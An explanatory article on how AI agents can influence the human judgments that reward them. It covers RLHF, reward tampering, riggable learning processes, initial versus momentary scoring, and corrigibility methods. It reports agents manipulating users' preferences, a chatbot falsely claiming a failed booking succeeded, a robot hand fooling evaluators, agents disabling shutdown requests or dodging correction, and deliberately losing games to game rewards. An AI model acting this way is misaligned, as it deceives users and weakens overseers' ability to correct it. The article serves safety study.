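# Evaluating AI agents with fixed, counterfactual or separate evaluators

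## How can an agent change the judgments that reward it?

Fixed, counterfactual and separate evaluators are three ways of scoring an AI system on people's judgments without letting the system raise its score by changing those people. They address a problem in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an *agent*, tries out behaviour, receives a number called a *reward* for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In chess, the rules settle the reward, and no move can change what counts as checkmate. Nobody has such a rule for a helpful answer or a good film recommendation, so developers ask people. An *evaluator* is a person, group or model whose judgment becomes the agent's reward.

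Evaluators, unlike the rules of chess, react to what the agent does. They read its answers, follow its advice and form habits around it, all of which affects their next judgment. *REALab* (2020), a study of agents that interfere with their own feedback, assumes that an agent's actions can influence any channel through which people tell it what they want. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, which suggests that the problem is real.

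### How judgments become reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps, which developers repeat in practice. Developers start with a model that can already produce passable outputs. For a chatbot, this is a language model trained on a large body of text.

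Step one is to collect judgments. The model produces answers, and people typically see two of them side by side and say which they prefer. Step two is to fit a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict those preferences. The standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

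Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score that the reward model assigns, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The predicted probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₁ scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Fitting the model means adjusting r until these predictions match the choices people made.

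In step three, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize its outputs' scores on r, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The formula has no term for why somebody preferred an answer. The data records answers preferred for being correct in the same way as answers preferred for being flattering, so step three pushes the policy towards both.

RLHF is no longer the only method used in this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. RLHF still dominates where the aim is style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure. In those cases an agent could gain by changing its judges' opinions, which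 it can't do when the judge is a program that checks sums, because the program has no opinions.

An agent could change a rater's judgment within a single comparison, since the rater reads both answers before giving a verdict. It could also do so between rounds, because the people who judge the next batch of outputs may have already read the last one. This matters most when the judges are the product's own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Training against it, alongside objectives for helpfulness and safety, raised such reactions by 28% in live tests. The increase could mean that the answers improved or that users became easier to please, and counting reactions cannot distinguish the two.

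### Alice and her assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. Even if the assistant had no part in her change of mind, it is unclear whether it should follow her earlier or later instructions.

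Now suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well. The best policy by that measure is to ignore her original wish and support unhealthy eating habits. The reward accurately reflects Alice's satisfaction at the end, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

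The same paper gives a starker, numerical example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but exposure would make him want to. The agent loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob still dislikes it, and gains 100 for each later one. If Bob scores each step according to his state of mind at that step, the agent's total is zero after two steps and positive after three. The best policy for any planning horizon longer than two steps is therefore to make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

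A shorter horizon would remove the incentive in Bob's case, but not in every case. Clickbait gets a high reward immediately and disappoints people later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. The pattern extends beyond systems that follow one person for months. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF also resembles scoring by a person's final state, since raters compare finished answers in retrospect. On that reading, a model can win the comparison by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or choosing what to leave out. The correspondence is loose, and the paper presents it as one interpretation of RLHF among others.

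### Reading the path as a diagram

The trouble with Alice's assistant fits on one line:

action → Alice's worry about her health → Alice's judgment → reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a fuller version of this notation, called a causal influence diagram. A square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is the reward it maximises, and a circle is any other relevant variable. A solid arrow means that the variable at its tail can affect the one at its head. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's tail when it makes that decision.

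*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that makes the notation useful. A diagram allows an agent an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to that variable and on to the reward. In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the chain is complete and the system may gain by shifting opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the system might well do better if they had been different, but it can't have an incentive to control them because no arrow leads from the decision to them.

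An "incentive" here means that policies which move a variable in a certain way score higher than policies which do not, and training favours higher scores. The agent needs no intention and no model of the user's mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate this with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The recommender's records for the two are identical even though their interests differ, and those interests will affect the next click and may shift with the next recommendation. Recommendations can therefore affect reward through interests that the system never records, and Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that any practical redesign of the records would prevent this.

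A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but a complete chain of arrows shows only that one is possible, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. A diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, which takes an experiment or a simulation to measure. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated political recommendations and found that a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more reliably. The simulation was far smaller than any real platform, and its users had opinions that recommendations could shift. It shows that an ordinary algorithm will learn to shift users' opinions when doing so is possible and rewarded, but not how strong that incentive is on an actual news site.

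An agent with no incentive to change people's political beliefs may still shift them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Their main example is people's preferences. Removing the incentive to manipulate something delicate makes an agent safe only if that thing is also stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Their approach therefore assumes that people's beliefs are stable, which they offer as a hypothesis.

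### Changing the evaluator and misleading the evaluator

Suppose a customer hires a decorator to plaster a wall smooth, and the decorator leaves a rough patch. The decorator could still get a good review by misleading or changing the evaluator, who here is the customer. Pushing a wardrobe in front of the patch *misleads* the customer, whose standards stay the same but who has a false picture of the work. Spending the week persuading the customer that rough plaster has character *changes* the customer, who then sees the whole wall and likes it.

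In terms of arrows, the routes to reward look like this:

```
intended:    action → outcome → what the evaluator sees → judgment → reward
misleading:  action → what the evaluator sees → judgment → reward
changing:    action → what the evaluator wants, believes or feels → judgment → reward
```

A rough test is to imagine showing the evaluator a complete and true record of what the agent did. If the high score drops, the agent misled the evaluator. If it stays high, the agent either did good work or changed the evaluator, and the record alone is not enough to tell which. If Alice's assistant convinces her that fast food is harmless, it has changed the evaluator, because she will judge every meal by that belief even after she sees the receipts. If it instead orders a burger and tells her it ordered a salad, it has misled her about what it did.

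An agent can alter the rule that scores it or alter what that rule receives. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, illustrate each with a toy world in which an agent in a small grid is supposed to push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In the first, the grid contains switches that set how much reward each object brings, and the best policy for a standard agent is to make both rewards positive and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. In the second, the scoring rule stays the same, but the agent can attach fake diamonds to its own field of view, which the rule reads. The best policy there is to cover the view with fakes and walk to the goal. The analogy with people is imperfect, since a human evaluator's standards can't be set with a switch, but the same distinction applies.

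An agent can mislead its evaluators without using words. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the viewer instead, because the evaluators could not tell this from a real grasp.

With language models, the two kinds start to overlap. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the failure. After training, it misled users by claiming that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether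 the trip was a good idea, which comes closer to changing what the user wants.

In another setting, simulated users were undecided about a harmful step such as trying cigarettes. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience that put them in a better mood, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and the share of users who took the step rose greatly. Harmful behaviour of this sort appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. The simulated users were language models, and the paper acknowledges that the cigarette setting is unrealistic, so the results are better evidence that this kind of training can produce such behaviour than of how often real users would reward it.

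Misleading an evaluator and changing one require different remedies. Better information helps an evaluator whom the agent might mislead, but it does little about one whom the agent has already changed, who would give the same high score even if they knew every fact. An evaluator whom the agent has never changed can still believe a false report. Designs meant to protect the judgment differ mainly in which of these two problems they address.

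### Three places to cut the path

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that a recommender has an incentive to change a user's opinions only if its content affects those opinions and the changed opinions affect its reward. Removing either link removes the incentive. The first link is hard to remove from any system meant to inform or advise people, so designers usually target the second.

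Developers can score the assistant by what Alice wanted before it began to interact with her. They can also score it by the standards Alice would have had if it had done nothing or had followed some chosen default policy. Or they can have someone else score it, typically a paid rater who reads the conversation but did not take part in it.

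## When does a reward source count as beyond the agent's influence?

Whichever evaluator a designer chooses, it works only if the agent cannot influence its verdict. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two mathematical tests for this. The paper studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it, which is what "online" means in the title. Every question such an agent asks a person is also an action that affects its score. The paper mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so the algorithm does better if it gives the user the password.

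### How an agent learns what to pursue

A *history* is the ordered record of everything the agent did and observed in one run. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each history. An *environment*, μ, is one way the world might be, and it determines how likely each observation is after each action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior*, ξ, which assigns a probability to each possible environment.

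A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function. Suppose Alice's assistant adopts whatever diet she last endorsed. If a history ends with her asking for fast food, ρ gives probability 1 to the function that rewards fast food.

The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

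Read from right to left, the formula takes the score of a history h under each reward function, weights it by the probability that the process gives that function, and averages the result over the histories that the policy is likely to produce. A policy can therefore raise its value either by bringing about histories that score well, as intended, or by bringing about histories after which the process gives a reward function that assigns higher scores.

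A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there has to be a table, η, that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment and satisfies

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history appears on the right-hand side only in the last term, the probability that the agent is in environment μ given what it has done and seen. The agent's actions can help it learn which environment it is in, but they can't change which goal is correct there.

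A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift the result on average. Let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the process gives them after history h. The process is unriggable if

Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

comes out the same for every policy, both at the start and from any point part-way through a run. If the choice of policy makes a difference, the process is *riggable*.

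Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because substituting the formula with η into the average removes π and leaves only the prior probability of each environment and the reward functions that η assigns to it. Ordinary evidence works the same way. Someone about to open a letter may expect to learn something from it, but can't expect it to make them more confident of one particular answer, because then they would already be more confident.

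### One question to a parent, under three priors

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function yields 10 and the doctor reward function yields 1, whichever parent the child asks. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but changing only the child's beliefs about the parents can move it from one category to another.

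| What the child believes | Chance of hearing "banker" from the mother / father | Expected reward from asking the mother / father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% / 50% | 5.5 / 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | 50% / 50% | 5.5 / 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
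| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% / 0% | 10 / 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the answer is already fixed and either of them can report it. If the child knows how their answers differ, the child learns nothing new by asking. Choosing which parent to ask then amounts to choosing a career, and the mother's answer brings ten times the reward.

The numbers are the same when the parents answer independently as when they agree, and the two cases differ only within individual worlds. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in this world or in the one where both parents say "banker". The rule makes the child certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in both worlds. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father is equally likely to be in this world or in the one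 where both say "doctor", so medicine must be right in both of those. The world where the parents disagree would then need two correct answers, so no table η can exist. In that world the choice of parent determines the career, and the process counts as unriggable only because the child doesn't know which parent would give which answer.

In a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong argued that such ignorance is unstable. The child has to think the two ways the parents could disagree are exactly equally likely, which would be an unusual coincidence. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker", while the father's answer remains a toss-up. Asking her is now worth 10 and asking him is worth 5.5. If the child could have found the diary all along, the process was riggable from the start, because the definition applies at every point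 during a run. Parents who have agreed beforehand don't create this problem, since a diary would change the child's forecast of both answers equally. This matters for capable agents, which can learn a lot about the people they deal with.

### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one. The two processes give each observation the same probability after each action, and they have the same average reward function after each complete history. The value of a policy depends only on these quantities, so both processes favour exactly the same behaviour. However, the matching process may need a larger set of possible environments. The set of all deterministic environments, in which any sequence of actions leads to one definite sequence of observations, is always large enough.

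For the parents with independent answers, the original four worlds suffice, but the goals in them have to change:

- Where both would say "banker", the goal is 1½ times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which pays 14.5.
- Where both would say "doctor", it is 1½ times the doctor function minus half the banker function, which pays −3.5.
- Where they would disagree, it is half of each, which pays 5.5.

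A child who hears "banker" is equally likely to be in a world where both parents would say "banker" or in one where they disagree. The average of the goals in those two worlds is the banker function, worth 10. After "doctor", the average is the doctor function, worth 1. The child therefore behaves as before, although the goals in the individual worlds are now mixtures that neither parent recommended.

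In a more natural equivalent from Armstrong's post, a ghost has an opinion about the right career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the child hears the same answers with the same probabilities. Finding the ghost's diary would do no harm, because it would change the forecast of both parents' answers together.

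The theorem proves only that two descriptions lead to the same behaviour, given one set of beliefs. An unriggable process may not be learning a real fact about anybody, and it can still go badly wrong.

### Winning by losing

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin decides its colour. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns a point if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. If it does and the coin lands heads, it will play white and earn its point if white does not win.

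The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would average half a point per game by playing to win, and can lose almost every time it tries, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1. Swapping leaves the average goal unchanged but changes which goal goes with which colour, and the test for rigging does not detect that change.

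The equivalence theorem also applies to this game. Describing the game as uninfluenceable requires including possible worlds in which the coin lands heads if the agent keeps its goals and tails if it swaps them. The agent still swaps its goals and loses on purpose under that description, because every policy has the same value as before. To protect against this, a designer needs the reward to depend on a fact that the agent's actions don't affect in plausible worlds.

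### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes allow a worse problem. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". We now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function ends up applying.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

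Asking the father is better by one point under both functions, but the choice of parent also determines which function applies. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 9 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so a child who maximises the value of the learning process asks the mother. The child would still ask her if the penalty were anything below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. The agent follows one policy although another would do better under every reward function that the process could select. Bob's agent did something similar when it turned him into a conspiracy theorist, though the later Bob approves of the result. In the parent example, nobody, banker or doctor, has any reason to approve of incurring the penalty.

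The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Even the chess agent does not, since throwing the game is bad under one of its possible goals but good under the other. For any riggable process, the paper proves that the reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of the learning rule, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process can therefore look harmless for a long time. If banking and medicine each gave a reward of 5, and asking carried no penalty, the child would have no reason to favour either parent. The process would still be riggable, and this would start to matter once one career gave a higher reward than the other.

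### Correction while the agent is running

Developers usually want to be able to change an agent's goal after it starts work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains that developers may have specified the wrong goal, the agent may have learned the right goal badly, or the goal developers want may change over time. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it was correcting a mistake in what it had trained the model to pursue.

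Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Whether people step in depends on what they see and how they feel about it, and the agent's actions affect both. The agent could hide a fault, charm the person who would have reported it, or provoke a change that makes its goal easier.

An uninfluenceable process closes these routes, but designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", which the paper leaves as an unsolved problem. If the designers get a definition wrong, the immunity that stops the agent from tampering with its goal can also stop people from correcting that goal. The paper's remedy, which uses the answers people would have given had the agent followed a fixed default policy, carries the same risk. The paper suggests looking for compromises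 that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, though it does not propose one.

Another approach lets people correct the agent but removes its incentive to interfere with the corrections. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) covers techniques that adjust an agent's rewards so that it does not manipulate the probability of some event, or so that it acts as if the event were certain or impossible. The event might be a person switching the agent off or changing its reward function.

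Hudson's method has the same aim, and he explains it with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. A tile on the direct path may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

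Hudson begins by letting the agent refuse any change to its goal without penalty, so the detour to the button is pointless. The agent then predicts the reward it would get from each action if it refused all changes, and it receives that amount whether or not it refuses. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie between accepting and refusing. Suppose the direct path is worth 10, the detour 9 and the bonus 0.1. Going straight is worth 10.1 if the agent accepts the change and 10 if it refuses, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. The agent also gives no weight to rewards from later actions, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

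Hudson proves that this conversion works for nearly any goal without loss of performance. One condition is that interfering with the correction channel must always have at least a small downside for the agent, because the method does not discourage interference that has none.

This does not solve the problem with Alice's assistant, because the converted goal favours the same actions as the original until a correction arrives. An assistant that maximises Alice's later satisfaction would keep encouraging her to eat badly. It would readily accept a correction, but Alice would be content and have no reason to send one. The correction would have to come from someone whose judgment the agent has not changed.

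### Is there a fact to learn?

Correction and immunity would be compatible if a correction were only evidence about a fixed fact. Corrections work this way in the *off-switch game*, which Hudson summarises. An agent that is trying to serve a person's goals, but is unsure what they are, accepts a shutdown because the request is evidence that shutting down is best. The game belongs to a wider family of *assistance games*, in which a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows, and the agent has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Because the function is fixed, a correction can change only the agent's beliefs about it.

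Armstrong doubted that this was enough. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, he argued that the agent also needs "bridging assumptions" to infer preferences from the behaviour it observes. If a diner keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends, that is evidence that the diner likes it, but it is much weaker evidence if the diner owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

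A bad rule for inferring rewards can produce the same behaviour as rigging. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after someone had forced them to take it. An agent that assumes people know their own reward function has to find a function that fits both reactions. One candidate places a high value on heroin whenever the agent has forced it on the person before asking, and the best policy under that function is to use force. The agent arrives at this function by predicting both reactions and finding a goal that explains them, without tricking any part of itself or pushing its estimate in a convenient direction.

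Forbidding every change of taste would also be wrong. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Mild persuasion seems acceptable here, but the designer has to judge how it differs from forcing heroin on someone.

Shah accepted much of this. He claimed only that an agent that plays an assistance game optimally will not rig the learning relative to the game's prior, and he agreed that a bad prior or update rule would still cause trouble. Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging when the agent is learning about something truly beyond its influence, but he warned that a process may only appear to be of this kind. For example, an agent might start with even odds on whether people want cake or death and update on whatever its programmer tells it. If death is easier to produce, the agent gains by tricking or bribing the programmer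 into saying "death", even though the process looks like ordinary learning from evidence.

There is also disagreement about whether human values are already settled when the agent starts work. Optimists about value learning assume that they are, and treat behaviour as imperfect evidence of them. Critics reply that people do not yet have coherent values about large questions, such as how the distant future should go. People form these values through reflection, so an agent that infers them from today's behaviour will get them wrong. On this view, the agent is interpreting people, and its own conduct may affect which interpretation ends up fitting them.

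An optimist can answer that a person's values are implicit in how their brain works before they begin to reflect. If values appeared only at the end of a long process, it would be hard to explain why anyone should care now about the outcome, unless they already valued it. The critic can agree that people value thinking things through but deny that their conclusions are already implicit in valuing it.

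The dispute matters less for everyday preferences. Whether Alice wants to eat better this month is plausibly a fact before her assistant does anything, and it would be much the same in many different circumstances, so an uninfluenceable process has a clear target. But her view of what makes a whole life go well may depend heavily on what she reads and whom she talks to. The designer then first has to decide which course of reflection counts, and different decisions could give different reward functions, each equally safe from the agent's influence.

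## What happens when outcomes are scored by the preferences people held beforehand?

Alice's assistant went wrong because its reward depended on preferences it had helped to shape. An obvious repair is to base the reward on what she wanted when she first asked for help. Nothing the assistant does later can change those earlier preferences, so it can't improve its score just by soothing her worries. How well this works depends on the person's state when scoring began and on how the outcome they wanted comes about.

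### A decision process with a changing judge

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a single reward function assigns a number to what happened. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

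- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible *cognitive states* of the person
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person would score events, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The model represents influence by including both the agent's action and the person's next cognitive state in T. The same person can also score the same step differently in different cognitive states.

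The paper defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if developers ran it on that person in that state. The result can include much that few people would call a preference. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will rate an offer of breakfast poorly, and a method that assumes people choose well may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Developers who score outcomes by a person's initial preferences therefore risk scoring them by that day's moods and mistakes too, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method can fully separate these from preferences.

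It might seem simpler to treat the cognitive state as one more part of the world and return to a single reward function. But this only changes the notation. When a person moves from one cognitive state to another, somebody still has to decide which of the two should score the step. The paper calls a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. The designer then has to choose a formula for the total, and two simple candidates are:

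momentary scoring: U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

initial scoring: U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Both sums run from step 0 to step H − 1, where H is the planning horizon, and differ only in the last symbol. θₜ is the person's state at step t, which the agent may already have changed, and θ₀ is their state before the agent acted. Momentary scoring, which the paper calls real-time reward, is close to what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over a long period, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

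### Bob with all his numbers

Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them after exposure, is the paper's main example. Showing him a conspiracy theory makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state by the next step. The rewards, which Carroll and colleagues print for a mathematically identical example, include a score for leaving him alone:

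| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the agent uses momentary scoring. Leaving him alone throughout earns 10 points a step, or 10H over H steps. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, or 100(H − 2) in total.

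| Horizon | Leave alone throughout | Expose throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Exposure scores higher than leaving Bob alone when 100(H − 2) is greater than 10H. This is true at any horizon H longer than two steps, even though leaving him alone now has a positive score. Stopping part-way does not help the agent, because Bob the conspiracy theorist scores being left alone at −100.

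These numbers are invented, but the pattern is more general. The paper proves a theorem for simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way for the person to change back. Over a long enough horizon, momentary scoring favours influence whenever the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it. The agent loses reward once, when it changes the person, and benefits at every later step, so a large initial loss only delays the point at which influence produces a higher total reward.

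A defender of momentary scoring could reply that, if the numbers are right, the converted Bob is better off and the agent should convert him. This assumes that scores from different times can be added and that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, both of which philosophers dispute. One might instead argue that Bob's initial penalty of −100 is too small and should grow with the horizon, because he is objecting to a whole future as a conspiracy theorist. But then the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither version would have a reason to stop inflating its scores.

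Initial scoring uses only the row of rewards for Bob's starting preferences. If he starts in his natural state, that is the top row, where ten steps of leaving him alone earn 100 points and ten steps of exposure lose 1,000. The design handles this case well because it never scores outcomes by the converted Bob's preferences, so the agent gains nothing by converting him, whatever the horizon.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when scoring begins, the bottom row applies at every step. Ten steps of exposure earn 1,000 points and ten steps of leaving him alone lose 1,000, so the agent feeds him conspiracy theories throughout. If he returns to his natural state and wants to be left alone, the agent converts him again, because his first-day preferences still determine the score. Without the agent, he would have lost interest after one step. Holding people to preferences they would otherwise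 have outgrown is called *lock-in*.

Bob's rewards come from an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but at 100 once she has energy. Many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. Because every number is the same in the two cases, no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right, and somebody has to judge whether the earlier preferences deserve authority.

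An agent can also lock in a person's preferences by keeping them from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot and a person working together in *Overcooked*, a cooperative kitchen video game, and suppose that doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. At first the person cares about the team's score and about delivering plates, but not about onions. They would lose almost nothing by picking up an onion on the way across the kitchen and dropping it in a pot, and this would raise the team's score. But delivering that one onion would make them enjoy both tasks equally, and they would then prefer a way of playing that is worth less by their initial preferences. A robot that maximises those initial preferences therefore has a reason to block the person's way to the onions.

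### Derek gets what he wanted

An agent with initial scoring can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would find that he disliked the life.

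Under initial scoring, the best policy is to get Derek writing and keep encouraging him for as long as the process runs, because the ambitious Derek values being a poet and the later Derek's dislike isn't counted. Under momentary scoring, each step of his life as a poet would subtract 10 points, or 500 over 50 steps, so the best policy would be to leave him alone. The paper points out that the −10 could be any number, so an agent could satisfy someone's initial preferences by making them arbitrarily unhappy.

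The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant raises its score by changing what the person wants. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The assistant can leave him alone or make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three or four. By his initial preferences, drinking one unit scores −1 and drinking two scores 0. The assistant can get him to drink two only by persuading him to aim for three. Charlie then drinks the amount he first wanted but scores the result at −5, because he is worried and still missing his target.

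The routes in these examples look like this:

```
Bob:      action → what he wants → his judgment → reward
Charlie:  action → what he wants → what he does → outcome → reward
Derek:    action → outcome → reward
                   outcome → what he wants
```

Scoring outcomes by people's initial preferences removes the agent's incentive to change Bob's judgment, because his later judgment no longer affects the reward. The agent can still gain by changing what Charlie wants, because people act on what they want, and changing their wants is one way to bring about a good outcome that depends on their behaviour. In Derek's case there is no incentive to remove, since the change in what he wants leads to no reward. A fixed standard therefore removes the reward for changing a person's judgment, but it leaves other reasons to change the person and doesn't prevent accidental changes.

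Initial scoring can also remove useful feedback. In the paper's clickbait example, an agent that uses momentary scoring over a long enough horizon shows proper news until the last step, because earlier clickbait would disillusion users and lower its later scores. With initial scoring, the agent shows clickbait at every step, because the low scores that disillusioned users would give it don't count.

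### Planning with the current goal

Fixing the standard once and for all is not the only way to stop an agent from gaining by changing it. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, analyse *current-reward-function optimisation*, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. In this setting the reward function is part of the agent's software, and people can update it while the agent runs. Let Rₖ be the reward function installed at step k. The agent chooses its next action by simulating possible futures and adding up their rewards:

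standard agent: Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

current-reward-function agent: Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

A standard agent can raise its total by arranging for the next reward function, Rₖ₊₁, to give high rewards. An agent that scores future outcomes with its current reward function can't, because Rₖ₊₁ does not appear in its sum. At the next step, however, it will plan with whatever reward function is installed by then, so an update can make it undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after an update, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency*. How the agent responds to correction depends on whether it takes this inconsistency into account when planning.

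In the grid world, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that gives 1 point for each rock in the goal area and subtracts 1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the function so that it rewards diamonds. The grid also contains the switches described earlier, which flip the two values.

An agent that plans for later changes can predict that it will start gathering diamonds after meeting the user. Its present reward function penalizes diamonds, so it walks around the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores later changes plans as if its present goal will govern all its future moves. It is indifferent between passing the user and avoiding them, and it has no use for the switches. It therefore does not try to escape correction and ends up gathering diamonds, as its designers intended.

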